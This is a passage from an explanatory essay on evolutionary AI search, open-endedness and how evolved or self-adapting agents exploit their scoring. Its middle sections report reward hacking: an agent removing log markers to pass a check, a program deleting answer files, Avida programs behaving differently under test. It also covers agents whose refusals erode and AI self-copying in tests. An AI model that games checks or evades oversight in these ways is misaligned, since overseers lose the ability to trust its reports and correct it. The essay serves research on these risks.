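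novelty = (*d*₁ + *d*₂ + … + *d*ₖ) / *k*

The most novel candidates become parents, and some join the archive. In the five-bit example, a string's behaviour could be its number of ones. If the other strings have 0, 0, 1 and 2 ones and *k* = 2, another copy of 00000 has a novelty of 0. A string with three ones has a novelty of (1 + 2) / 2 = 1.5, so it becomes a parent even though it scores only two points. Strings with four ones and then five will be novel next, so the search reaches 11111 even though that was not its goal.

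Lehman and Stanley tested this on a simulated robot in a maze where the direct route to the goal led into dead ends. They evolved the robot's neural network with NEAT in both versions of the experiment, and the search solved the maze in 3 of 40 runs when they selected for closeness to the goal and in 39 when they selected for novelty. Ending up in a dead end soon stopped counting as novel, and eventually robots could only reach new places by steering better.

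The maze's walls helped novelty search by limiting where a robot could go. In an open field, a robot could keep being novel by driving further and further away. Someone also has to decide which differences count as novel. If novelty search compared the robots' colours, it would produce robots of many colours that couldn't drive.

### Archives of diverse solutions

In 2015, Jean-Baptiste Mouret and Jeff Clune introduced MAP-Elites, one of the methods behind AlphaEvolve's database. It brings the fitness score back but compares only similar candidates. The programmer chooses a few traits and divides their possible values into a grid. For a walking robot, the traits might be height and weight. Each cell holds the best candidate found so far with that combination of traits.

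The loop picks an occupied cell at random, copies its candidate with a mutation, scores the offspring, and works out which cell the offspring belongs in. The offspring goes into that cell if the cell is empty or its occupant has a lower score.

Like the Darwin Gödel Machine's archive, the grid keeps mediocre candidates that may have excellent descendants. For example, a good tall robot may descend from a short one that would have been eliminated if it had to compete with all the others.

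Diversity can also be useful in itself. In 2015, Antoine Cully, Clune, Danesh Tarapore and Mouret used MAP-Elites to build an archive of about 13,000 ways for a six-legged robot to walk. The gaits differed in how much each leg touched the ground. When they damaged a leg, the robot tried promising gaits from the archive and usually took less than two minutes to find one that worked.

However, the grid has a fixed number of cells, and once each one holds a very good walker, the search can only make small improvements. MAP-Elites may find thousands of solutions to the problem it is given, but it doesn't generate new problems.

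### Environments that evolve with their agents

POET, short for Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer, generates its own problems. Rui Wang, Lehman, Clune and Stanley introduced it in 2019. It evolves obstacle courses along with simulated two-legged walkers that try to cross them. The courses contain gaps, stumps, stairs and rough ground. The first course was flat, and the first walker could not yet walk. From then on, the outer loop repeated these steps:

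1. It trains each walker on its own course, using an evolution strategy.
2. Every so often, it copies some of the courses whose walkers are doing well and changes the obstacles. It rejects new courses that are too easy or too hard for the existing walkers, and favours those that differ most from earlier ones.
3. It tries walkers on one another's courses. If a visitor does better than the resident, a copy of the visitor takes over.
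4. When there are too many courses, it retires the oldest.

Transfers between courses were important. One walker had learned to cross flat ground by shuffling with a knee near the floor. A copy of it moved to a course with stumps, where it had to stand up to get over them. Its upright descendant later returned to the flat course and outperformed the shuffler. When the team trained new walkers directly on some of the hardest courses, the training failed.

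POET's walkers eventually ran out of new challenges because the courses could contain only the obstacles that the team had programmed. A 2020 version used small evolved networks to draw more varied landscapes. It also came with a measure of progress, which counts the courses that were neither too easy nor too hard when created and that some walker later solved. The original POET's count levelled off, while the new version's was still rising when the run ended.

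This is one of the more practical measures of open-endedness, since it doesn't require a person to judge what is interesting. But it depends on the thresholds for "too easy" and "too hard", and a count that rises until the end of a run could still level off if the run continued.

### What counts as open-ended

Artificial-life researchers have usually tied open-endedness to evolution. In 2014 Lisa Soros and Stanley proposed four conditions that an evolving world must meet to be open-ended. Individuals must satisfy some minimal criterion before they can reproduce. New individuals must create new ways of satisfying it, as trees did for animals that live in them. Individuals must make their own decisions about how to interact with the world. Finally, the way the system represents individuals must not limit how complex they can become. The pole-balancing population described earlier fails the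 second condition, since a cell full of one agent's descendants offered nothing new to its neighbours.

Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, define open-endedness without reference to evolution. A system is open-ended to an observer if it produces a series of items that are both novel and learnable. The observer tries to predict each item after studying the earlier ones. Let ℓ(*t*, *T*) be the observer's error in predicting item *T* after seeing the first *t* items, averaged over any randomness.

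The series is novel if, for every *t* and every later *T*, there is a still later item *T*′ with ℓ(*t*, *T*′) > ℓ(*t*, *T*). This means that an observer who stops studying the series at *t* will eventually meet an item that is harder to predict than item *T*, whichever *T* we choose.

The series is learnable if ℓ(*t*′, *T*) < ℓ(*t*, *T*) whenever *t* < *t*′ < *T*, meaning that more study always makes a given item easier to predict.

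A made-up example shows how the two fit together.

| Items studied | Error on item 4 | Error on item 5 | Error on item 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| 3 | 1 | 2 | 3 |

The errors rise along each row, which shows novelty, and fall down each column, which shows learnability. A television showing random static fails the novelty test because the observer soon learns all it can about static. If someone keeps switching the television to a different random pattern, the picture stays surprising, but studying the old patterns doesn't help the observer predict the next one.

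Whether a system is open-ended depends on who is observing it. A system that designs aircraft might be open-ended to an engineering student, but a mouse couldn't learn anything from the designs, and a sufficiently advanced alien might find nothing new in them. Hughes and colleagues treat human observers as the most important, partly for safety reasons.

Their examples show how broad the definition is. AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human Go players, counts as open-ended because it kept finding strategies that surprised experts, who could then learn from them. Wikipedia may also count as open-ended for a person who reads its articles in order of difficulty, at least until she starts forgetting earlier ones.

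Hughes and colleagues distinguish endless open-endedness from the kind that lasts for a limited time. AdA, an agent that learned to solve tasks in a simulated world with 25 billion task variants, kept gaining abilities for about a month of training before the limits of the tasks and of its own neural network caused its progress to level off. Researchers can test only the limited kind, because no finite experiment could show that a system is open-ended forever.

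The paper's title makes a stronger claim. Hughes and colleagues argue that an AI that surpasses humans at a wide range of tasks must be able to keep making discoveries, and that training on ever-larger fixed collections of text is unlikely to be enough. The first claim is plausible almost by definition, but it describes what such an AI could do once it existed and doesn't settle whether people would have to build it by evolution. Hughes and colleagues suggest both evolutionary algorithms and reinforcement learning.

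### AI-generating algorithms

Clune (2019), in *AI-GAs*, proposed the most ambitious use of these ideas. He called the usual approach to AI the manual path, in which researchers invent building blocks one at a time, such as attention or external memory, and hope that someone will eventually combine them. His incomplete list of building blocks has dozens of entries, and he thought that combining them all might require an effort like the Apollo programme.

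His alternative is an AI-generating algorithm, a program that starts with something simple and learns how to produce general AI. It has three parts, which he calls pillars. The first searches for the neural network's architecture, meaning how its parts connect. The second searches for the network's learning algorithm. The third generates the environments the network learns in, and Clune thought it was the hardest and least studied. POET was an early attempt at this third part.

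Clune gave two main reasons to expect this to work. The first was that learned systems had replaced hand-designed ones in many fields. Programmers once wrote the rules computers used to detect edges and textures in images, but since about 2012 neural networks have learned their own. When Clune wrote, an architecture found by automated search held the record on ImageNet, a standard image-recognition test. The second reason was the feasibility argument.

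He acknowledged that evolution used "unfathomable amounts of computation" and that researchers would need to learn which parts of it they could leave out. He still thought his approach was more likely than the manual path to produce general AI first.

Byrnes disagrees in *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI* (2021). (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is roughly what Clune calls general AI.) He accepts that an outer search might adjust some settings of an AI that people designed, but he objects to a picture in which an automated search does most of the design work, the programmers can't explain how the result works, and the finished AI no longer needs the search. He applies the same objection to gradient descent if it is supposed to invent the AI's way of learning.

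In his preferred analogy, the code engineers write corresponds to the human genome, and training corresponds to what a person learns in one lifetime, so engineers do the job that evolution did.

Byrnes argues partly from the history of technology. The Wright brothers studied soaring birds but designed their aeroplanes themselves instead of evolving them, and people also invented every well-known learning algorithm. He also argues that automated search works well for programs that run quickly, because it has to run them millions of times, and that are too complicated for a person to write, such as one that recognises a truck in a photograph. It suits learning algorithms less well, because they can take weeks to run on a large computer and their principles are simple enough for people to work out.

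If training is like a lifetime and engineers supply the genome, then nobody needs to repeat a billion years of evolution, and the computation required is far smaller. A human brain has just under 10¹¹ neurons. Shulman and Bostrom's figure for a very simple model of a neuron is 1,000 operations per second, which gives about 10²³ operations for thirty years of human life. A more realistic model needs 1.2 million operations per second for each neuron, which gives about 10²⁶. Grok 4's training used more operations than either estimate.

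Events since 2021 mostly support Byrnes on this point. As far as anyone outside the companies knows, gradient descent sets the weights of every leading language model, and people largely designed the architectures and learning algorithms. Greenblatt attributes much of the improvement in the newest models to better or larger pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. The EGGROLL experiment showed that evolution can also pretrain a model, but that it takes far more computation.

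But Byrnes assumed that automated search would produce a tangled black box that ran many orders of magnitude more slowly than a design programmers understood. A language model can search for designs by writing ordinary code, which people can read and computers can run efficiently. AlphaEvolve has already improved code used to train Gemini. Engineers also increasingly work with AI tools, which Greenblatt estimated in April 2026 made engineering at OpenAI and Anthropic about 1.6 times as fast. So AI systems are beginning to take over the engineers' share of the work that evolution did, roughly as Clune hoped.

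Evolutionary search plays a supporting role in this. It mainly helps improve what surrounds the weights, such as training code, prompts and harnesses, and sometimes helps with fine-tuning. None of this re-runs evolution from the beginning, because the search starts with a model that has already learned from an enormous amount of human writing. Hughes and colleagues see this as an advantage, since such a model has learned something about what people find interesting and can use it to suggest changes and judge which results are worth pursuing.

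### Open-endedness without self-copying

Making a search open-ended usually changes what the outer loop selects for but keeps the loop. Novelty search still copies the robots it selects, and MAP-Elites determines which candidates stay in the grid. In POET, a walker can reach another course only if the loop tests it there and copies it, which the walker does not control. AlphaGo and AdA didn't have to be populations of self-copying programs either, since each was a learning system that a training program kept updating.

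A system can therefore be open-ended without containing anything that copies itself. Self-copying doesn't guarantee open-endedness either, since Tierra's programs eventually stalled.

Giving more of the work to a language model does not change this by itself. If a model wrote POET's new courses, picked the interesting ones and suggested improvements to the walkers, it would supply the variation and much of the selection. But the outer loop would still make the copies, and the walkers would be no more able to reproduce than before.

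## How evolved systems exploit the measure they are selected on

The outer loop selects which systems to copy by score alone, so any trait that raises the score will spread, whether or not the designer meant to reward it.

Suppose a programmer wants to evolve a program that sorts lists. Of the first 100 candidates, 99 are genuine attempts at sorting that pass five of the ten tests. The other cheats by exploiting a flaw in the tests, and passes all ten without sorting anything. Under score-proportional selection, it leaves on average twice as many offspring as each of the others. If copying is exact, the ratio of cheating programs to genuine ones starts at 1 to 99 and doubles each generation, so after seven generations it is about 128 to 99. In the Price equation, the covariance between cheating and number of offspring is positive, and its effect on the spread of cheating is the same whatever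 causes it.

A program that solved the problem and passed all ten tests would score just as well. But a program that exploits the tests is often simpler than a real solution, so it tends to evolve first.

### Cases from digital evolution

In *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018), Lehman, Clune and colleagues published 32 surprising stories from other researchers, including first-hand accounts of evolved systems exploiting the measure they were selected on. Because they asked for surprising stories, the collection can't show how often this happens, but they think it is probably the most common way that digital evolution surprises the people who use it.

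In 1994 Karl Sims evolved simulated creatures made of blocks, with small neural networks controlling their joints. He wanted them to move across land, so he scored each one by its average speed over the ground during ten simulated seconds. He got tall, rigid creatures that fell over, instead of creatures with legs. Some turned somersaults as they landed, which carried them further. Sims solved the problem by letting each creature settle before the scoring began.

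Peter Krcah later tried to evolve creatures that jump. He first scored them by the greatest height their centre of gravity reached, and some evolved into tall towers that never moved. He then measured how far the block that started lowest rose above the ground. Some creatures evolved into long poles with a few large blocks on top. They toppled head first, which swung the foot of the pole into the air, and scored nearly ten times as well as before without jumping.

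GenProg repairs faulty software by evolving changes to it, and a candidate's score depends on how many tests it passes. Researchers gave it a faulty sorting program, with tests that checked whether the output was in order. GenProg produced a version that always returned an empty list, which has nothing out of order. In a separate experiment, the score measured how closely a program's output matched the correct answers stored in files. One candidate deleted the files when it ran, and the scoring code then gave every candidate a perfect score.

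Ellefsen, Mouret and Clune wanted to evolve neural networks that could learn which objects were food and which were poison. Every generation, they changed which objects were edible, so that a network would have to learn this during its own lifetime. The best networks had hardly any connections and ignored most of what they sensed. The researchers had always presented food and poison alternately, so a network could get a high score by eating every second object. Presenting the objects in random order removed this shortcut.

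### When a language model makes the edits

Random mutations exploit loopholes by accident, but a language model that proposes the changes may understand how the scoring works. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* reports that programs in AlphaEvolve experiments often exploit loopholes in their scoring. One program defined a new type of list that changed the meaning of "length". A language model now checks each experiment for known loopholes before it starts, but programs still exploit others.

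*Discovering KV Cache Eviction Policies via LLM-Guided Program Evolution* (2026) describes an attempt to evolve a rule for choosing which pieces of stored information a language model should keep when memory is short. One evolved program kept all of them, because the evaluator didn't check how many it kept.

The Darwin Gödel Machine produced a similar result when Zhang and colleagues used it to reduce a fault in Claude 3.5 Sonnet. When the input became very long, the model sometimes wrote out a made-up tool call and result, such as a report that all the tests had passed. The team scored agents from 0 to 2 on how well they prevented this, using markers that the agent's code added to its log whenever it really used a tool.

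Over 150 rounds, one agent reached a score of 1.67 by making real progress on the fault. Another got a perfect 2.0 after only two changes in its lineage. It had removed the markers, despite an instruction to leave them alone, which disabled the check without fixing the fault.

The language model may not have meant to defeat the check, since a comment in the new code describes the change as a switch to a more structured log. The agent would have got its perfect score either way. But intelligent editing probably does make the problem worse, since the agents gamed the score more often when they could see the checking code than when the team hid it.

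*Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents* (2026) warns that in an evolutionary search, a single cheating candidate with an inflated score can be chosen as a parent so often that the rest of the search becomes worthless. Its remedy is to have a separate agent inspect each candidate's code and bar any that cheat from becoming parents.

### How common it is, and what reduces it

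*Auditing Harness Tampering in Self-Improving Agents* (Wang, Zhang and Shao, 2026) used a language model to look for this kind of change in the published records of several self-improving systems. The model flagged at least one change in 63.1% of the Darwin Gödel Machine's rounds. The best agents at the end of the runs carried an average of 3.5 flagged changes, some inherited from the first ten rounds.

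These figures are rough. The audit counted many kinds of fault in how a system runs, scores or records its agents, including some that were accidental or didn't raise the score. In trials, the auditor found 74.9% of planted faults but also flagged 6.3% of harmless edits. At that rate, a round with ten harmless edits would trigger at least one false alarm almost half the time.

*SpecBench* (2026) measured gaming more directly by checking whether an agent's improvements to code still helped under more realistic conditions. The score rose without real benefit in 26.4% of cases after 10 steps of optimisation and in 57.8% after 100.

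More optimisation doesn't always have this effect. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that spent eight days rewriting its own research agent. Each version could see one set of scores while it worked on its tasks, but the system chose which version to keep using different scores, from data the agent never saw. An agent that gamed the visible scores would therefore gain little.

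The team then tested the agents on a kind of task that had played no part in selection, speeding up code for graphics chips. They counted a result as gaming if the code ran faster in isolation but didn't speed up a real training program. The gaming rate fell from 55% for the first agent to 32% for the last, compared with 39% for an agent that people had spent two years developing. There were only 38 test cases, so chance could explain some of the fall, but there is no sign that eight days of selection made the agents more prone to gaming.

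The final agent also patched a scoring program that crashed on every test case if a single one failed. The repair was legitimate, though it would also tend to raise the agent's score. It is a little uncomfortable that an agent could alter its evaluation at all.

### Agents that lose safe behaviour as they adapt

A score can also do harm by leaving something out. A coding benchmark, for example, gives an agent no credit for refusing to write malicious software, so an agent that adapts to the benchmark may stop refusing. Several recent studies have tested this on agents they call "self-evolving", a loose use of the term because many of these are single agents that accumulate experience and leave no descendants.

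Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, examined four things an agent can change: its model, memory, tools and workflow. In one memory experiment, a coding agent spent three rounds on SWE-bench problems and wrote down the strategies it had learned. The researchers then asked it for harmful code. It refused 54.4% of requests with the strategies in its prompt, down from 99.4% without them. When they told it to treat its memories only as references, the refusal rate rose to just 66.9%.

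In the workflow experiment, an automated search ran for 20 rounds to find a better way to solve programming problems. The winning workflow produced three answers and combined them or chose among them. It tended to favour detailed answers, and the most detailed answer to a harmful request could be the most harmful one. Refusals fell from 36.3% to 5.6%.

Shao's team also followed a simulated customer-service agent for 100 rounds. It behaved safely until it granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating. From then on, it treated refunds as a way to get high ratings. Like Sims's falling creatures, it had found an easy way to score well, but it learned this from experience instead of evolving it.

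In the tool experiment, agents across eight models created or reused tools unsafely in an average of 65.5% of cases. This result is harder to interpret because there was no comparison with agents that didn't keep their tools.

Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, tested whether harmless experience alone can make agents less safe. They gave memories of ordinary tasks to agents based on seven language models, and all seven became more likely to carry out harmful requests on each of three benchmarks. The memories included examples of completing tasks but none of refusing them. To check whether longer prompts caused the change, the team replaced the memories with extra instructions of the same length. On a web-browsing benchmark, GPT-4o carried out 51% of the harmful requests with memories, 38% with the extra instructions and 37% with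 neither. Adding memories of refusals made the agents carry out fewer harmful requests, but also led them to refuse some harmless ones.

The largest comparison is *SEABench* (Das, Viswanathan and colleagues, 2026), which tested agents based on three recent models on 48 sequences of personal-assistant tasks, such as arranging medical appointments. One version of each agent could rewrite its instructions, memory or tools, and the other stayed fixed. The adapting agents received feedback on whether they had completed a task, but never on whether they had done so safely. One of them built a tool that hid sensitive details only when asked to, instead of by default.

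Adapting agents completed 47.2% of the final tasks, compared with 35.7% for fixed agents, but they failed on safety in 43.9% of the tasks, while the fixed agents never did. The safety gap is partly an artefact, because the team had revised the tasks to find cases where only the adapting agent failed. Across every version of the tasks the team tried, the adapting agents failed 1,105 times in 3,435 attempts and the fixed agents 833 times. This comparison is fairer, though it still comes from a search for failures.

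| Study | What the agent could change | Measure | Without adaptation | With adaptation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shao and colleagues | Memory | Harmful coding requests refused | 99.4% | 54.4% |
| Shao and colleagues | Workflow | Harmful coding requests refused | 36.3% | 5.6% |
| Zhao and colleagues (GPT-4o) | Memory, prepared in advance | Harmful web requests carried out | 37% | 50% |
| Zhao and colleagues (Claude 4.5 Sonnet) | Memory, prepared in advance | Harmful web requests carried out | 17% | 23% |
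| Das and colleagues (all versions of the tasks) | Instructions, memory or tools | Safety failures | 24.3% | 32.2% |

### Gaming a score and favouring one's own copies

People who breed AI systems can therefore get traits they didn't choose, even when they control all the copying. But a trait that exploits a score isn't necessarily a drive to survive or spread. Sims's falling creatures had many descendants only because his program copied the fastest ones. After he changed the scoring, falling over no longer helped them produce offspring.

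The program that deleted the answer files is an even clearer example. Its rivals received perfect scores too, so deleting the files gave it no reproductive advantage. The customer-service agent got better ratings for giving refunds, but those ratings did not lead to any copies of it being made.

A language model might still generalise from one trick to a broader habit. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) points out that a model can learn a narrow trick, such as skipping difficult tests, without acquiring a general drive for reward. But after training that rewarded gaming, two models' behaviour depended more on what they believed the grader wanted. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), GPT-4o showed no misalignment on the main test after training on examples of gaming, though its internal activity associated with a "toxic persona" increased.

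*The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* (2026) argues that even behaviour that looks like self-preservation can be a side effect of pursuing some other goal, without any survival drive, because a system can't finish its task if someone switches it off.

The case from Avida is the only one that concerns reproduction itself, since Avida's programs copy themselves. Charles Ofria wanted to study how populations cope with high mutation rates, so he needed to stop the programs from evolving to copy themselves faster. After each mutation, his system measured the mutant's copying speed in a separate test environment and deleted the mutant if it was faster than its parent.

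Copying speeds stayed level for a while and then began to rise. The programs had evolved to respond to a difference between the test environment and their normal one. They stopped copying in the test but copied faster than their ancestors outside it. This could evolve without any program understanding that it was being tested, because Ofria's rule deleted mutants that were fast in the test and left any that were fast only outside it to multiply.

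Ofria made the test resemble the normal environment more closely, but this only slowed the programs down. Some evolved to use the abilities that sped up their copying at random, which gave them a fair chance of passing the test and still let them copy faster afterwards. He finally succeeded by tracking copying speeds in the normal environment and deleting any program that copied faster than its ancestors. He could do this because the programs could not copy themselves outside Avida.

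## Whether an AI made by evolution must itself evolve

An AI made by evolution need not go on evolving. The search that produces it requires variation, inheritance and differences in reproduction, but the outer loop can supply all three, so the finished system can have none of them.

Google found the image classifier AmoebaNet by evolutionary search, but AmoebaNet need not go on evolving. Once the search was over, engineers could train the winning layout one last time, freeze its weights and make only exact copies. Selection could not act on these copies because they would not differ from one another.

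### Process and product

"Evolved" describes how a system came to exist. "Evolving" describes what is now happening to the population it belongs to. All four combinations occur.

| | Evolving now | Not evolving now |
|---|---|---|
| Evolved | Descendants of Tierra's first program, while Tierra is running | AmoebaNet with its weights frozen |
| Designed | Tierra's hand-written ancestor, and open-weight models that other people fine-tune and merge | A chatbot that its maker runs only in exact copies |

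(Open-weight models are ones whose weights anyone can download. To merge two models is to combine their weights into one.)

A system doesn't need an evolutionary origin to evolve. Ray wrote all 80 instructions of Tierra's ancestor himself, and its population began to evolve once it was making imperfect copies. An evolutionary origin isn't sufficient either, since AmoebaNet was produced by evolution but doesn't go on evolving.

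A system can move from one box of the table to another without changing. If someone posted the frozen AmoebaNet online and thousands of developers modified it and reposted their versions, it would become the founder of an evolving family. Because examining a model alone can't show whether it will evolve, Rana and Singh want regulators to examine the system around it too. An AI can also start the move itself. Müller and colleagues note that AI systems have already copied themselves without authorisation in tests. They agree that evolution didn't cause this copying, but they think the copying could allow uncontrolled selection to start.

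*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) makes a similar distinction for models trained in the ordinary way, by gradient descent. It compares this training to the development of a single organism, and compares evolution to the choices developers, consumers and regulators make about which models to use, ban or copy. A model can be trained without ever going through that selection.

### Family trees of models

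Open-weight models are the most important case of designed systems that may be evolving. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) analysed 1.86 million models on Hugging Face. Developers often record which model they started from, and the paper uses these records to assemble family trees. One IBM language model had 146 recorded descendants. Eighteen were its children, and only two of those had children of their own. Some families on the site are nearly 40 generations deep.

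The team compared models by their labels (such as licence, language and task) and documentation, but not by their weights. Models in the same family resembled one another much more than random pairs did, so these traits are at least partly inherited.

Models on Hugging Face that were made from the same parent resembled each other more than they resembled the parent. Random copying errors would have the opposite effect. If a parent has 100 traits and each child changes five at random, a child differs from its parent in five traits and from its sibling in nearly ten. On Hugging Face, siblings tend to change in the same direction. When two developers each make an English-only version of a model that supports ten languages, the two versions resemble each other more than either resembles the original.

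Languages drift from many toward English alone as models are derived from other models. A derived model's documentation is on average about half as long as its parent's. About 30% of derived models have documentation containing a phrase such as "automatically generated", so some of the resemblance between models with the same parent may come from developers using the same software.

More surprisingly, parent and child had different licences in 15% of some 320,000 cases, and the changes were mostly from restrictive licences toward permissive ones. Google's Gemma licence requires anyone who passes on a modified model to include the same agreement. Yet when the children of Gemma models list a different licence, it is most often Apache 2.0 or MIT, which have no such requirement. Relabelling a model doesn't cancel the original terms, but it is a well-documented case of descendants losing something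 the maker wanted them all to inherit.

Markets and developers' habits may be exerting evolutionary pressure, as Laufer and colleagues suggest, but changes between parent and child models belong to the Δ*z* term of the Price equation, which is separate from selection. If every developer made English-only versions, the whole population would soon be English-only even if no model had more descendants than another. Detecting selection requires checking whether models with a particular trait leave more descendants. Compressed versions of models are far less likely than fine-tuned ones to have descendants, which is some evidence of selection. Still, the evidence for variation and inheritance on Hugging Face is much stronger than the evidence for selection.

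Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026) tested selection directly in *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, using populations of 20 agents. All the agents ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and differed only in their system prompts, the standing instructions given to the model before each task. Each agent began with 1,000 units of money and earned 100 per round for answering an arithmetic problem. In one market, a wrong answer cost 500 units. In another, wrong answers carried no penalty, but each token (a word or part of a word) the agent wrote cost one unit. An agent that wrote 309 tokens, the average at the start, would lose 209 units a round and go bankrupt in the fifth.

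When an agent went bankrupt, the outer loop picked one of the five most profitable agents and had the language model rewrite that agent's prompt to create a replacement. For comparison, the team ran a version without money, in which the loop replaced two agents at random each round. They ran each version ten times, for 25 rounds.

| Version | Accuracy, first and last rounds | Tokens per answer, first and last rounds |
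|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers cost money | 37%, 94% | 312, 443 |
| Tokens cost money | 37%, 10% | 309, 160 |
| Random replacement | 38%, 67% | 310, 383 |

Accuracy rose somewhat even with random replacement, perhaps because rewriting tends to make prompts more elaborate, though it may have been chance. Both markets ended up far from that baseline, so selection affected accuracy. The agents didn't know how the market paid them, received no feedback and remembered nothing from earlier rounds. The population of agents evolved even though engineers had designed the underlying model and it never changed.

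Accuracy collapsed in the second market even though that market did not penalise it. Agents that wrote less tended to make more mistakes, so selection for short answers also produced more wrong ones.

### Darwinian spaces

The philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith treats evolving as a matter of degree, rather than the yes-or-no question it is in the two-by-two table. In a 2009 book, he imagined a "Darwinian space" in which every population has a position and each dimension is a property that affects how the population evolves. O’Connor (2012), in *Peter Godfrey-Smith, Darwinian Populations and Natural Selection*, describes five dimensions, a list that Godfrey-Smith called incomplete.

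Fidelity of inheritance is how closely offspring resemble their parents. When fidelity is very low, good traits disappear faster than selection can accumulate them, which biologists call an error catastrophe. Something like this probably killed the Tierra populations whose programs grew too long for the mutation rate. Abundance of variation is how much the members of a population differ.

Competition is the degree to which one individual's reproduction reduces that of others. It is intense in Tierra once the memory is full, and weak among bacteria that have more broth than they can use.

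A fitness landscape is smooth if a small change to an individual makes only a small difference to its reproductive success. The landscape is smooth for the task of finding the string with the most ones, but not for the deceptive version of that task. *Darwinian Populations and Natural Selection* (Dennett, Sterelny and colleagues, 2011) explains that a population on a rugged landscape can get stuck with a poor design because no gradual path leads to a better one.

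Finally, reproductive success can depend to varying degrees on an individual's intrinsic traits, such as a wolf's long legs, and on luck, such as whether lightning strikes the wolf. If luck determines nearly everything, the population changes at random and doesn't adapt.

These properties are hard to quantify. O'Connor imagines one landscape that is moderately smooth everywhere and another that is half flat and half rugged. Both could have the same average smoothness, but populations would evolve very differently on them. Godfrey-Smith was content with rough values such as high and low, and the placements below are no more precise.

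| Dimension | Genetic algorithm | Darwin Gödel Machine | Tierra | Open-weight models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fidelity of inheritance | High, if mutation is rare | High, since a child is an edited copy of its parent | High | Fairly high, though labels change quickly |
| Abundance of variation | High at first, lower as the strings become alike | Moderate, with few children but large edits | High | High |
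| Competition | High, since the population size is fixed | Moderate, since agents compete to be parents but the archive keeps them all | High | Moderate, since developers have limited time but one model doesn't displace another |
| Smoothness | Depends on the problem | Uneven, since one edit can break an agent | Moderate, thanks to Ray's forgiving language | Probably uneven |
| Dependence on intrinsic traits | High | Fairly high, though having many children counts against an agent | Fairly high, though parasites need hosts nearby | Moderate, since a famous maker or an early release also helps |

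In most rows of the table, a genetic algorithm is closer than the model market to a textbook case of natural selection. Yet a programmer controls everything about a genetic algorithm, while no one controls the whole model market. A population can therefore have a high position in this space and still be under human control.

Boudry and Friederich also consider how far intelligent agents direct the process, which they think is the most important dimension. In Tierra, no one directs selection once Ray has set the rules. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, a language model directs the variation and people set the tests. In the model market, developers choose both the changes and the parents, though each developer chooses only for their own purposes. Boudry and Friederich also point out that traits pass between lineages. Developers merge models and borrow one another's methods, so a new model may inherit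 as much from rival models as from its recorded parent. As this happens more, the population looks less like a branching tree and natural selection has less effect on it.

Populations can also move through the space over time. Godfrey-Smith's example is the cells of an animal's body. Their distant ancestors were single-celled organisms that competed with one another, but a liver cell's line ends when the animal dies, since only eggs and sperm contribute to the next generation. How much a cell multiplies depends largely on its location in the body. Godfrey-Smith calls the change from competing organisms to body cells "de-Darwinizing". The liver cell is a close biological parallel to AmoebaNet, because natural selection produced it but now has little effect on it.

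The change is reversible, though. *Autogenic transitions in individuality* (Rainey, 2026) gives the example of transmissible cancers. In one of these, tumour cells from a single Tasmanian devil escaped its body's controls and now spread from animal to animal as a separate evolving population.

### Copying that comes from outside

Unlike tumour cells, most AI systems can't copy themselves. *Some Thoughts on AI Stimulated by Michael Wooldridge's Book* argues that computers can't evolve to succeed humans unless they learn to replicate without human help and keep getting better at it. But a population can evolve even if something else copies its members, as Spiegelman's RNA did.

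Rainey (2023), in *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI*, shows that the environment can make selection possible among things that cannot reproduce on their own. Suppose bacteria in a pond form mats around reeds, with one mat to a reed. The mats have no means of reproducing as mats, but when one dies, a few cells from another drift over and start a new one. Selection among mats can then begin, because the spacing of the reeds keeps the mats separate and each new mat resembles the one its cells came from. Rainey calls this arrangement ecological scaffolding.

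A laboratory experiment that he describes works the same way. Researchers put a mixture of two strains of bacteria into 60 small wells. The strains differed only in whether they glowed red or green, so an even mixture looked yellow. Every two days, the researchers chose 30 of the 60 communities, took two samples of about 100 cells from each, and used them to start 60 new communities. The green strain grew slightly faster and took over when they chose at random, but yellow persisted through all 35 rounds when they chose the yellowest communities. The communities had offspring only because the researchers transferred samples, but selection among them was still strong enough to overcome the green strain's advantage.

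The outer loop of a genetic algorithm is a scaffold of this kind, and so is a website where people post modified models. Evolution that relies on a scaffold is easier to stop, because whoever controls the scaffold can take it away.

Rainey himself applies the idea to AI by imagining a rule that parents must copy the contents of their AI devices onto their children's. The algorithms would then pass from parent to child along with genes, and selection could act on each person and device as a unit, even though the device can't reproduce. By contrast, he describes today's large language models as having "persistence without descent", because companies keep retraining and updating them without producing a population of offspring. That description fits a chatbot controlled by one company better than it fits the model families on Hugging Face.

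Scaffolded populations sometimes evolve the ability to do what the scaffold did for them. In mathematical models of Rainey's communities, cells evolve interactions that restore the right mixture of colours, so offspring communities still resemble their parents after the scaffold is removed. Communities that reliably pass on their colour have more successful offspring, so selection favours cells that help them do so.

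Whether something similar could happen in an evolutionary search depends on how much of reproduction the loop leaves to the candidates. A genetic algorithm copies strings as accurately as its programmer wants, so a string would gain nothing by helping with the copying, even if it could. The Darwin Gödel Machine leaves more to its agents. It discards any child that can't edit code, so selection preserves an agent's ability to write a modified version of itself, a substantial part of reproduction. But the loop still selects the parents and provides each child with a place to run. An agent that learned to start extra copies of itself would gain nothing under the loop's rules unless those copies got into the archive.

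### Whether evolution leaves a drive to survive

A system that has stopped evolving may keep the traits that evolution gave it. A neutered cat will never have kittens, but it still runs away from dogs. An AI made by evolution might likewise keep a drive to survive long after its makers stopped changing it.

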